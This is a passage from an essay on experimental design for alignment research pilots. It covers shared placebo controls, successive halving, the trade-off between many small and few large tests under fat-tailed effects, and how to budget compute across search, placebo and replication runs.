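Researchers who test several methods don't need a separate placebo arm for each, as long as the methods involve the same kind and length of training. Suppose that *k* methods get *n* runs each and the shared control gets *m*. The variance of the difference between one method and the control is

s² × (1/n + 1/m).

Every comparison uses the control, so an extra control run improves all of them, while an extra run of one method improves only one. For a fixed total of *kn* + *m* runs, the variance is smallest when

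m = √k × n.

With nine methods, the control should get three times as many runs as each method. Giving each method and the control six runs takes 60 runs. Giving each method four runs and the control 12 takes 48, with the same precision. If each method had six runs and its own six-run control, the total would be 108.

For a leaderboard of 150 methods with one run each, the rule gives about 12 placebo runs, an increase of 8%. In the August 2026 search, that would have been 6 GPU-hours for each failure. An error in the shared control affects every comparison, so the control needs its full number of runs even when a team is short of compute.

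### Dropping half the candidates each round

A team can also save compute by dropping weak candidates early. In successive halving, every candidate starts with a small compute budget. After each round, the team drops the worse half and doubles the budget for the rest. If 64 candidates start with 1 unit each, the sixth round has 2 candidates with 32 units each. Every round uses 64 units, so the total is 384, whereas giving all 64 candidates 32 units would take 2,048. If each round can continue training the saved models instead of starting again, the total falls to 224.

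The procedure fails when the ranking reverses with scale. Here are two invented candidates, one with an immediate effect and one whose effect grows:

| Budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain of B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

B ends up twice as good as A. But if 32 other candidates gain more than 2 points in the first round, the team drops B after that round and never learns how good it would have become.

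Ordinary noise does much less harm. The best of 64 candidates is typically about 2.35 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow bell curves, its chance of surviving the first cut depends on how closely first-round scores correlate with final ones:

| Correlation | Chance that the best candidate survives |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 9% |

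The first cut does almost no harm when the correlation is like the one found for pretraining data. But it usually removes the best candidate when the correlation is negative, as it was between the therapist role and the other two settings in the work of Eshuijs and colleagues.

The risk depends on what the larger budget is used for. More seeds and more test items on the same model only reduce noise, so they can't cause a real reversal, but longer training or a larger model can. A team can protect itself by picking four of the rejected candidates at random and giving each the full 32 units. This uses another 128 units, for a total of 512, which is still a quarter of the units needed to test every candidate fully. The results also give the team an estimate of how good its rejected candidates are.

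### Many small tests or a few large ones

Halving still requires choosing how many candidates to start with. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar question for internet companies, which test a product change by showing it to a random group of users. A company with a limited number of users can test many ideas on a few users each, or a few ideas on many users each.

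The better choice depends on how common very large effects are. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few ideas are far better than the rest. For large x, the share of ideas with an effect above x is proportional to 1/x^α, where α is the tail coefficient, so a smaller α means a fatter tail.

The preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), explains the dividing line with a simple example. A company tests each idea on *n* users and adopts it only if its measured effect is at least 5 standard errors above the average. It will then find almost every idea whose true effect is more than 7 standard errors above. The standard error is σ/√n, where σ measures the variation between users, so these ideas are worth about

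∫ x · x^−(α+1) dx, from 7σ/√n to infinity, which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2).

Doubling the number of users multiplies this value by 1.4 if α is 2, by 2 if α is 3, and by 2.8 if α is 4. Two tests of half the size are therefore worth more than one full-size test if α is below 3, and less if it is above 3. Even a small test can find the few ideas that provide most of the value when the tail is fat, but it will rarely change what the company does when the tail is thin.

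Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of about 19 million users per experiment. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.2. They calculated that running 20% more experiments, each with fewer users, would have increased the total gain by 18.5%. For two measures of long-term use, α was about 4, which favours fewer, larger tests, although these estimates were less certain. They warned against applying the results to newer products or to other fields.

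*Ranking by Lifts* (2024) points out that this model leaves out false discoveries and the cost of putting an idea into practice. That cost is important for alignment pilots because a large training run may cost more than all the pilots that led to it, whereas a website can adopt a new button cheaply.

Small tests can also have too little data to measure the outcomes that matter most. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large experiments on popular website changes, such as rounded buttons, where claims of benefit often came from small tests. Even with a median of 2.4 million users, the experiments were too small to measure effects on revenue per user reliably.

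Nobody seems to have estimated α for alignment techniques. A share of headroom can't exceed 100%, so the power law can't hold for the very largest effects, but a few techniques could still account for most of the benefit. A pilot with a handful of runs could detect an effect as large as the one inoculation prompting had in Anthropic's production training. Small variations of one method are unlikely to include one with such an unusually large effect, so running many small tests is most promising when the ideas are very different from each other.

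### Which test to use in a small pilot

The advice of Li and colleagues to recruit a very small trial from a single group comes with a rule for choosing the group. It is the one with the highest value of

(w × expected effect in the group + covariance with the effect in the whole population) / √(cost per participant),

where w is a positive weight. The covariance is high when the group's result is a good guide to the result for everyone.

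One realistic worked example is based on a large American education trial with 6,320 students and six types of school. A pilot with fewer than 323 students did best when it included only the type of school where researchers expected the largest benefit. With more than 823 students, a representative sample did better than that single type.

In an AI pilot, the groups could be different combinations of model and test. Suppose that the average candidate has no effect, and that true effects vary equally in a cheap setting and a realistic one. If their correlations with the effect in use are 0.5 and 0.9, the realistic setting is worth up to

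(0.9 / 0.5)² = 3.2

times the cost per run. In the earlier example with 150 candidates, it was worth up to about 17 times the cost. The difference is in what the savings buy. With one technique, a cheaper setting pays for more runs of that technique, which make its result more precise. With a long list, the savings pay for still more candidates, and these add very little. A team with a long list can therefore afford to spend more on realism for each candidate.

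### A budget with placebos and a repeat

Suppose a team has 120 GPU-hours, enough for 240 runs of 30 minutes on a small model. True effects average zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, each run adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, and both follow bell curves.

If the team spends everything on the search, it can try 240 candidates once each. The winner will show an average gain of 14 points, of which shrinkage leaves 9. The team won't know how much of this gain is specific to the technique. It could instead divide the budget like this:

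| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| 150 candidates, one run each | 150 |
| Placebo | 12 |
| Five more runs for each of the best eight | 40 |
| Repeat of the winner, with new seeds and new items | 19 |
| Repeat of the placebo, on the same new items | 19 |
| Total | 240 |

The winner's true gain is now about 9.8 points on average, so the team gets a slightly better technique despite trying 90 fewer candidates. Those candidates would have added only about half a point, while retesting the best eight adds 1.3. The team also gets a comparison of the winner with the placebo that can detect a 2.7-point difference and isn't inflated by selection.

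If the team expects a fat tail, it should move some runs from the second look to the first round to try more candidates. It should keep all the placebo runs, because a large generic effect, such as the effect of random rewards on Qwen, would pass almost any outlier threshold.

The advice on small trials applies mainly to the first round. With one run per candidate, the team should use the one kind of test that best predicts behaviour in use for its cost. By the last stage it has 38 trained models, which it can score on many kinds of test without training more. It should still report results from the original kind of test separately, because only they show how much of the first-round gain was luck.

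All 240 runs use the same small model, so the plan can't show whether the results would reverse on a larger one. To check, the team would have to train the winner, a few rejected candidates and the placebo on a larger model. Three runs each of four techniques and the placebo, on a model ten times the size, would take about 75 GPU-hours, more than half of the original budget.

The placebo and the repeat are much cheaper. Together they take 50 runs, or 25 GPU-hours, and cost about $300 at the prices Upadhyay and colleagues use. The weak-to-strong search that preceded the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $18,000. If one GPU is enough for each two-hour run, another $300 would have paid for six repeats of the method chosen for that trial and six control runs.
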